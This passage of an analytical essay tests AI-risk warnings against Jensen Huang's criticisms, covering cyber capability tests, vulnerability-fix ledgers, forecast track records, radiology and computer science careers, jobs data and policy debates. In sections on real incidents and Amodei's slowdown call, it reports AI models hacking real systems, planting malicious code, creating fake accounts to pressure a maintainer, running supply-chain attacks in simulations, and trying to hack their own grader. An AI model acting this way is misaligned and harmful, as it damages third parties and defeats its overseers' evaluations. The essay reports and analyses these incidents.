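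The December result still falls short of a real attack on a well-run company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version has its safeguards on, so the test does not show that an ordinary customer could use it this way.

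The same tests bear on a warning from OpenAI. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's own rating system. In September OpenAI said that the model had reached that level. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* describes the level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and build working attacks on them, without step-by-step human guidance. In December the institute said its results supported the rating. This is about as well supported as a capability warning gets, because OpenAI set the threshold in advance, said when it thought the model had crossed it, and had support from a government tester within four months. Astra still had limits. In a separate outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved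 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of those in the top tier.

### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Harm depends on what attackers do with these abilities and how fast defenders fix their software. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded so far that year, over twice the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

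If the share of flaws that are exploited has held at 1.4% while the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, to roughly 1,400. The number of victims may not have doubled, because an attacker needs only one way in. The figures are consistent with a growing problem, but they do not show the sudden breakdown that some people expected after April.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in early November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been sent to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Two months earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle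 In* (Garrity, 2026) had counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes, so the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in that time.

VulnCheck's comparison makes the programme look worse than it is. Fixes amount to 0.6% of all findings, but maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not been told about. Of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers and that were either fixed or still waiting, about 4% had been fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even so, 4% after seven months is a poor result for a programme meant to get flaws fixed before attackers found them.

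The ledger is less useful for judging whether Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which the company had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but VulnCheck doubts that figure because it is unclear how Anthropic counts duplicates and withdrawn reports. If the rate is roughly right for the reviewed flaws, "thousands" was accurate. But outsiders cannot confirm from these totals how many are serious, and curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic's newer scanning service.

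Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws whose public catalogue entries credit Anthropic. The usual rate of 1.4% would give about six. Early repairs may have prevented some attacks, or the flaws may have been less useful to attackers than Anthropic's announcement implied, but the numbers are too small to tell.

### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 several models broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing them. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its own models between July and September. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One put malicious software in a public repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted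 evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported a similar break-in by a Meta model, and The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

These incidents confirm the capability warnings in a way that simulations cannot, because the targets were real and nobody had prepared them for the test. They also show that a model can do damage without a malicious user. They are weaker evidence that an AI would try to escape on its own initiative, since the models were carrying out hacking tasks that people had given them.

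In July, the AI Security Institute had an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that the institute then tested whether the model had behaved this way only because it believed nothing was real. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. In another set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

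The known damage from all these incidents was small. A prediction in 2025 that AI companies would lose control of models during tests would have been correct, but not a prediction that the first such failures would be disastrous.

### Who misjudged the pace of progress

Famous cases can mislead because people remember the warnings that were spectacularly right or wrong. Benjamin Todd is a writer who has long argued that very powerful AI may arrive soon. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) looks more broadly at 18 months of forecasts, including his own. The table gives some of these forecasts.

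| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI can do with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
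| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, were among the least accurate groups, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, though Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

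This counts against the general charge that the industry exaggerates what AI can do. Someone who had dismissed the company leaders and listened to more cautious people would have been further from the truth. But the charge is partly right about timing. If Todd's rule applies to the six to twelve months in Amodei's agent-swarm warning, the ability might arrive between March 2027 and September 2029.

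Most of the forecasts Todd scored were about test results and revenue, and none was about a disaster. The forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This difference is a good reason not to treat an accurate capability warning as evidence for the harm forecast that comes with it.

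Other reviews of past forecasts mostly support him, though their results are less dramatic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was close on most tests. The exception was a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters underestimated the models by 20 percentage points. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that one of its author's January forecasts already looked too conservative by early March.

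*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years, erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. That is a respectable score for a forecast many people considered absurd, but readers who took the scenario's dates literally were still alarmed too early.

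### Dated warnings that missed

Some prominent predictions have failed outright or come late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by early September and counted only one as a success, a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were:

- Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, the one Huang often cites.
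- Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman's forecast that AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025.
- Amodei's forecast, in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

Five cases are too few to show much, because one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The site also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less careful than average. Among the misses, Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce that year, and Amodei looks more early than wrong, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Hinton's mistake was more serious. AI did become good at reading scans, but he inferred what would happen to people's jobs directly from that ability.

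Amodei's most serious dated warning was about biological weapons. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might be able to fill in all the missing steps, allowing many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026, and no such attack is publicly known. In January 2026 he estimated that models perhaps double or triple the chance of success, which is alarming but well short of supplying everything an amateur lacks. The threat has developed more slowly than his testimony suggested, but he had called it a substantial risk, so the warning was not clearly wrong.

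People who play down AI have also made bad predictions. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The sceptical writer Ed Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Luu points out in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion. Sceptics rarely get as much criticism for such errors, perhaps because failing to warn of a danger is embarrassing only if it arrives.

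### Why extinction forecasts cannot be scored

None of these methods works for a forecast of human extinction. Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person says there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and another says 0%. If humanity survives, the first scores 0.01 and the second scores 0. If it does not, the first scores 0.81 and the second scores 1, but no one is alive to calculate the scores. The person who says 0% therefore gets the better score whenever anyone can check, whatever the true risk was.

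Each year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against the more pessimistic forecasts. If someone spreads a 10% risk evenly over ten years, one safe year should lower their estimate for the remaining nine only to 9.1%. The claim that doomers have been wrong for years is true only of those who predicted a catastrophe by a date that has passed. Huang would need a list of such predictions to support his remark that their record is "literally horrible."

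Predictions about the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe are easier to check than predictions of the catastrophe itself. A person who expects AI to escape human control should also expect models to become good at hacking, to exceed their instructions and to get past the barriers around them. All three happened in 2026. That should raise anyone's estimate of the danger somewhat, but it does little to settle the argument over extinction, because many people who think extinction very unlikely expected the same things.

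### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning that prompts people to prevent a problem can later look like a false alarm. Before 2000, many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and experts warned that these programs would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax.

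The Y2K bug was real, and after a hospital laboratory in Sheffield missed it, more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Critics of the spending on repairs reasonably point out that countries that spent far less, such as Italy and Russia, got through the new year with few problems. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had already fixed. The danger was probably genuine, and some of the money was probably wasted.

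The example shows two ways to test a claim that a warning averted a disaster. One is to check whether the fault existed, and the other is to look at what happened where nobody acted on the warning. The claim that OpenAI prevented a wave of fake news by withholding GPT-2 does poorly on the second test. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two researchers from Brown University published a copy of about the same size, and no such wave followed.

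Claude Mythos Preview does better on the first test, because its partners repaired real flaws that attackers could have used. The second test is harder to apply. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had some of the same abilities, and no catastrophe followed. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic worried too much, because GPT-5.5 was worse at turning flaws into attacks and came out after the repairs had begun. OpenAI has since restricted its own most capable security tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialised model answered 95% of advanced security requests in testing, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5%. Because both companies limit access, nobody knows what would have happened if they had released everything in April.

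## Whether fear of AI harms careers, investment and adoption

Huang's third premise is that fear leads people to avoid useful careers, invest less in AI and use it less. To blame public warnings for a loss in any of these areas, he would have to show that the loss happened, that fear of AI caused it, and that warnings caused the fear. Even then, warnings might account for only a small part of the loss. For example, if fear accounts for a third of the loss and warnings account for a third of the fear, warnings account for a ninth of the loss.

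### Radiology after Hinton's advice

Huang often cites Hinton's advice about radiology. In 2016 Hinton told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than they did within five years. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton also allowed for a longer timeline, as the fuller quotation in The New Republic includes "It might be 10 years".

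Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimates that the United States now has about 10% more active radiologists than it had then. Huang claimed twice that increase in July, though he may have had other years in mind. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% to 400. There are still too few radiologists. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology posts, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

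Huang's distinction between a job's task and its purpose explains part of this. Demand for scans also grew as Americans got older, more of them gained health insurance, and AI made imaging cheaper. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Payment rules helped too, because the government insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only image analysis. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

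His advice probably changed some people's plans. The New Republic's writer, who was a college student in 2016 and later became a doctor, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. This evidence is unusually direct because it connects a decision to a forecast, but it doesn't show how many people were affected.

The available figures do not suggest a large effect. Marit Health, which blames Hinton on its blog for scaring students off, reports that 5 to 7% of graduating medical students used to apply to radiology each year and that the share fell to 3.8% in 2015, the lowest in 25 years. But that was a year before Hinton spoke, and applications later recovered. The company also describes a longer-lasting obstacle, a 1997 law that froze the number of hospital training posts Medicare pays for. Congress did not expand that number meaningfully until 2021, and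 only six of the first 200 new posts went to diagnostic radiology.

Hospitals nevertheless offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's talk. If enough people apply to fill the places, a student deterred by Hinton's advice leaves a place for someone else. It could then affect who becomes a radiologist, and perhaps how good radiologists are, without affecting how many there are.

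The number of practising radiologists is a poor test of whether Hinton deterred people from the field. Someone in college in 2016 still had to finish a degree, then complete four years of medical school and a residency of five or six years, so most of those he put off would not have qualified yet. The number of training places would show an effect sooner, and it rose. His advice would have done serious harm if hospitals had followed it, but they did not. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she still worries the hype will discourage medical students and worsen the shortage.

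### Computer science students

Huang's April example was software engineering, and computer science enrolment has fallen since 2024. Four-year computer science programmes grew from 148,886 students in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026). Enrolment then fell 11% to 206,442 in 2025. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports a further drop of 12.4% this autumn, which would leave roughly 181,000 students, still about a fifth more than in 2018. Enrolment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2% over the past year.

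The same data do not support Huang's larger worry, that young people might skip college. Undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, although it fell by 0.7% among 18-year-olds. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, 12% of students even named concern about AI's effect on the job market as an important reason for going to college.

Gallup's survey is the best evidence that expectations about AI are changing what people study. It questioned 3,801 students in October 2025, and 16% said they had already changed their field because of AI's potential impact. Among technology students, 70% had given at least a fair amount of thought to switching, according to Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026). The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample came from a panel of volunteers. Gallup also did not ask whether students were moving away from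 AI or towards it. *A Growing Number of College Students Are Switching Majors* (Shibu, 2026) reports that 26% of the switchers went into social sciences and 17% into business, but 13% went into technology.

Students are still choosing some subjects that AI might affect. Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* sorted degrees by how many of their graduates' usual tasks AI could do. Enrolment in the most exposed group was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, because growth in engineering and other subjects outweighed the fall in computer science. Government Technology's *CS Majors Decline at UC for First Time Since Early 2000s* reports that computer science enrolment fell at every University of California campus except San Diego, the only one with an AI major. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes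 psychology and music students signing up for AI courses. Some of the decline in computer science is a shift from learning to program to learning to use AI, rather than avoidance of AI.

Students also had a more ordinary reason to leave, as fewer beginners were getting hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The cause was mainly a lack of hiring, not layoffs. Damia Sargent, who graduated in computer science this year with $96,000 of debt, told MarketWatch that she was working as a fast-food cashier while looking for a job as a web developer. A story like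 hers can make someone reconsider the degree without any warning from a chief executive. The University of California's previous decline followed the dot-com crash of the early 2000s, when students were reacting to a bad job market, not predictions about AI.

Huang can reply that the overall market for software engineers is improving. Ma cites data from the hiring site Indeed showing rising demand for them. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), also reports that advertised jobs for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. This growth is compatible with the payroll data if employers mostly want experienced people. It is harder to reconcile with an August ABC News report that developer postings had dropped, though the reports may differ because they cover different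 periods.

A student who starts a four-year degree this autumn will look for work in 2030. Aaron Reed, who runs the college Sargent attended, thinks falling enrolment and renewed demand could eventually create a shortage of graduates. His college benefits from higher enrolment, but his reasoning is sound. If he is right, the harm Huang described will appear several years after the warnings, so today's weak hiring of juniors does not disprove it.

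The last step in Huang's argument, from warnings to fear, is the hardest to support. Some students left before Amodei's best-known warning about jobs, in May 2025. Sargent says roughly half of her class dropped out within three quarters of starting in 2023. The number of computer science majors at the University of Michigan peaked that autumn. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (Farooqi, Pu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a student who was worried by news that big technology companies were replacing developers with AI. Some of that news may be exaggerated. SIEPR cites Altman's complaint that companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A company that does this frightens students to protect its own reputation, which seems worse than frightening them with a sincere forecast.

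Huang's best support comes from Goldman Sachs. Fortune (2026) quotes the bank's suggestion that students may be adjusting faster than in the past because of the "heightened salience of AI disruption". Warnings surely add to that salience, as do layoffs and ChatGPT. The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years* reports that the economist Jacob Light, who studied more than 50 million course sections, treats the decline as a warning sign, not as proof that AI caused it.

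Four-year programmes lost about 26,100 computer science students between 2024 and 2025. If fear of AI explained a third of the drop and warnings explained a third of the fear, warnings would account for about 2,900 of those students. Both shares are guesses, and nobody has measured either one.

### Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs

Whether those students made a mistake depends largely on whether Amodei was right. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) paraphrased him as warning that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years, and that unemployment could jump to 10–20%. He wanted companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming because, as Quartz quotes him, the makers of the technology "have a duty to be honest about what's coming".

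The forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030, so it is still open. He gave no probability, and because he said "could", the forecast would not be strictly wrong if the job losses never happened. People also tend to exaggerate it when they repeat it. Even SIEPR's careful review omits "entry-level" and says he predicted the loss of half of white-collar jobs, with unemployment of 20%.

Amodei could be right about entry-level office jobs and still be badly wrong about unemployment. If those jobs make up a tenth of all employment, and half of them vanished with nothing to replace them, about 5% of workers would lose their jobs. American unemployment was a little over 4% when Amodei made his forecast, so it would rise to about 9%, just short of the bottom of his range. Reaching 20% would require large job losses outside entry-level office work.

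Unemployment data have given him little support so far. In July 2026 Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had not materially raised unemployment (Fortune, 2026). SIEPR compared occupations by their exposure to AI and found that since 2022 the unemployment rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. If AI were destroying many jobs, the rise should be larger among the most exposed workers.

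Recent graduates have had a harder time than most, with unemployment reaching 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that this year's graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined official figures for June, July and August, when many new graduates enter the job market. It found no spike in unemployment compared with previous summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the result.

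This result and the 19% gap in the payroll data can both be true if many graduates are settling for work outside their field, because the two studies count different things. Sargent would add to the payroll gap because no software company employs her, but she doesn't count as unemployed because she has another job. The Economic Innovation Group looked for such a shift among computer science graduates and found almost none, although its data on their jobs stop in 2024.

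Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the 19% gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a smaller difference than payroll records do. SIEPR notes that hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken after the US central bank raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. With extra controls, the decline among young workers does not become noticeable until 2024, when AI was capable and widely used enough to be a plausible cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a separate study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that junior employment fell in companies that adopted AI compared with those that did not.

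Surveys of workers are much less alarming, but they miss the people most at risk. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers this summer, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The job-loss figure leaves out graduates who were never hired, because they had no job to lose.

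The table sets out what would count for and against Amodei by May 2030.

| Measure | Latest evidence | Would support him | Would count against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment | No material rise from AI | 10% or more, without an ordinary recession to explain it | Well below 10% |
| Employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs | 19% | About 50% | No wider than now |
| Rise in unemployment since 2022, most and least exposed workers | 0.77 and 0.85 points | A much larger rise among the most exposed | Similar rises in both groups |
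| Firms reporting that AI has affected employment | 5%, with gains and losses equally common | A large share, mostly reporting losses | Few firms, or an even split |

If the gap in the second row opened when ChatGPT appeared and kept growing at the same average rate, it would reach about 40% by May 2030. This projection is crude and covers only young workers in the most exposed occupations. Huang called the idea that AI will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense", but 40% is close enough to half that the phrase would be a poor description of what Amodei actually said. The unemployment figure looks much less likely on present evidence.

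Amodei has since softened his message. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him in May as changing the narrative, and he now says AI may expand some kinds of work as well as replace others. Huang, according to Ma, estimates that AI has added more than 500,000 jobs over the past few years. Even if all of them were in the United States, they would be about 0.3% of employment, too few to show up in any of these studies.

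People who gave up computer science after hearing Amodei will have received useful advice if the gap keeps widening, but some of them will have abandoned a good career unnecessarily if it closes. Falling enrolment is a harm of the warnings only if the gap closes, and students choosing a degree now cannot wait until 2030 to find out whether it does.

### Investment and use at work

Huang said in January that fear was deterring investment. There is little sign of this in the figures. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, sooner than superforecasters had expected. In March Nvidia forecast $1 trillion in demand for AI. Nvidia sells the equipment that fills data centres, so this is largely a forecast of how much computing capacity its customers will buy. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but fear does not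 seem to have left the industry short of money.

His claim about companies and workers who are too scared to use AI deserves more attention, because adoption is uneven. SIEPR collected several estimates:

- The US Census Bureau finds that about 20% of firms use AI.
- In a nationally representative household survey, more than 40% of people with jobs use it at work.
- More than half of the clients of Ramp, an expense-management company with many technology customers, pay for AI.

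The measures differ mainly because large firms adopt AI sooner and because each survey samples different people. All of them are rising quickly.

Companies that hold back on AI have reasons other than fear. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. SIEPR explains that AI does some tasks well and others badly, that workers need judgement to tell which is which, and that firms have to reorganise before they benefit. Businesses bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the economic gains did not appear until the late 1990s, and fear of computers was not the main reason for the delay.

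AI use is concentrated in technology and finance, where people have probably heard more about AI's dangers than most. If warnings put companies off, companies in these industries should be among the more reluctant to use AI. They may use it anyway because they have more to gain. Individuals can be worried about AI and still use it, as young Americans do.

### Schools, hospitals and data centres

Fear is more likely to slow adoption where an organisation answers to the public and has few competitors. A bank that refuses to use AI may lose customers to another bank, but a school that refuses will not usually lose many pupils. Its governors may also hear from more worried parents than enthusiastic ones. Any harm from excessive caution would be hard to see, because nobody knows what the pupils would have learned with AI.

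Some American universities, by contrast, are making AI part of their students' education. ABC News reports that Purdue has made AI a graduation requirement, Ohio State requires students to become fluent in it, and Harvard teaches first-year students how large language models work. These examples are weaker evidence about schools for young children, because university students are adults who will soon be looking for jobs, while parents of young children have more reason to be cautious.

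Hospitals already use AI for imaging, but the Medicare payment rule limits how far they can take it by keeping a physician involved. The rule would do this whether or not anyone had predicted an AI catastrophe. Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that it is unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a diagnosis. Caution about liability can slow adoption as much as fear does, and it would remain even if chief executives gave calmer interviews.

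Local opposition to data centres may be the most costly obstacle for the industry, since it can stop construction outright. This opposition would support Huang's argument if residents were objecting because they had heard that AI would take their jobs or kill them, but objections to noise, water use or higher electricity bills do not depend on any warning. To separate the two, researchers could check whether the mix of reasons in objections submitted to planning authorities changes after a prominent warning.

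### Anxiety among students and workers

Fear can also be a harm in itself, even if it doesn't change anyone's career. Farooqi and colleagues surveyed 28 computer science students at the University of Toronto and interviewed 25 of them. On a seven-point scale, the students gave an average of 4.54 to the statement that AI made them stressed or anxious about their career prospects. The paper reports that 23 of the 28 answered 4 or higher, but 12 of those chose 4, the neutral point, and only 11 went above it.

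The study is better evidence of how anxious students reason than of how many there are. Its average is imprecise because so few people took part. If individual scores varied by about 1.5 points, which is typical for such a scale, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points either way, just enough to include the neutral score. Worried students may also have been more likely to take part, since the researchers recruited through flyers and participants' own contacts.

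The students agreed most strongly (4.82) that AI had led them to learn new skills in their own field or made them want to, and they mildly disagreed (3.21) that they had considered leaving a field because of it. Many responded by learning more about AI, the opposite of what Huang fears. However, the survey could not include anyone who had already left computer science. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Farooqi and colleagues discuss, also found that worry about losing work to AI increased some students' motivation. Some of the surveyed students' anxiety had little to do with executives' warnings. International students were especially anxious because they needed a job to stay in Canada.

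*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), which Google DeepMind supported, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". The link was strongest among those who valued their work for its purpose, companionship or status and not mainly for the pay, which suggests that a promise to replace lost wages would not reassure everyone. But the survey cannot show that fear of AI caused the political pessimism, because a generally pessimistic person might expect the worst from both AI and politics. It also did not test whether warnings from AI companies influenced these views.

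Threats or violence against people who work on AI would be a far more serious harm. Connecting an attack to public warnings would require evidence of motive from a police investigation or a court, because an attacker may have read the warnings but acted for other reasons. Even a well-established case would reveal little about how the warnings affected the millions of other people who heard them and hurt nobody. But anyone who thinks a small chance of catastrophe justifies a warning should also count a small chance that the warning will lead someone to violence.

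## Whether warnings distort policy

Huang fears that frightened officials will write bad rules. In July he asked policymakers not to base AI restrictions on "science fiction", and by September he was saying that the industry needed no new laws.

A warning distorts policy when it leads officials to make a choice they would not make if they judged the risk correctly. The result can be too little regulation or too much. Reassurance can distort policy in the same way, so Huang's statements need the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

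An exaggerated warning distorts policy only if it changes what officials do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI agents will cause $500 billion of damage, and a testing rule would prevent a tenth of it. The rule saves $2.5 billion on average, so it is worth having if it costs $2 billion. Officials who believe the chance is 10% overestimate the danger but still make the right decision about the $2 billion rule. Those who believe it is 20% would accept the rule even if it cost $8 billion, far more than it saves on average. Underestimating the danger can also distort policy, because officials who believe the chance is 2% will expect to save only $1 billion and reject the $2 billion rule.

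A rule can also address the wrong danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says Anthropic has run into this several times with its own voluntary safety policy. He thinks that if a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He gives this as a reason he asked only for transparency laws while the risks were still unclear.

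Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so there is no direct way to measure how much warnings distort policy. A more practical test is whether a rule would still make sense to someone who thinks the danger is small. A duty to report serious incidents probably would, because it imposes little burden, but a ban on superintelligence makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is large.

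### The slowdown call of September 2026

A few days before Amodei's call, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of such a catastrophe within ten years above 10% (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not told people what to do about it.

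Amodei gave officials an answer two days later, on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says two things changed his mind about slowing down. One is that AI has begun to speed up the development of better AI. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

His best-known sentence builds on that incident. He supposes a swarm with greater capabilities but "a similar level of misalignment", meaning it is no better at respecting its developers' wishes. He worries that "in 6–12 months such a swarm could" take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails".

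The warning therefore applies only if capabilities keep rising and alignment does not improve. News reports that described it as depending on safeguards paraphrased it fairly. Amodei again gave no probability, so an official weighing the warning against the downsides of a slowdown would have had to guess the most important number.

The remedy he proposes is pacing, by which he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. This "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he writes. He thinks the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

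Altman and Musk backed Anthropic's CEO the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Musk also proposed that the leading companies test one another's models before release.

President Trump took the opposite view, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. On 14 September he telephoned Huang during a speech in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speaker for about five minutes. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reports in *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026) that Trump attacked AI regulation and called talk of AI's risks a hoax, and that Huang praised his grasp of the issue. The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also said that safety was mainly for the companies to manage.

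Amodei and Huang appeared separately on the same stage the next day, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. Amodei urged the industry to look at its own safety record. Huang told the audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Three months earlier, Huang saw a need for some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*).

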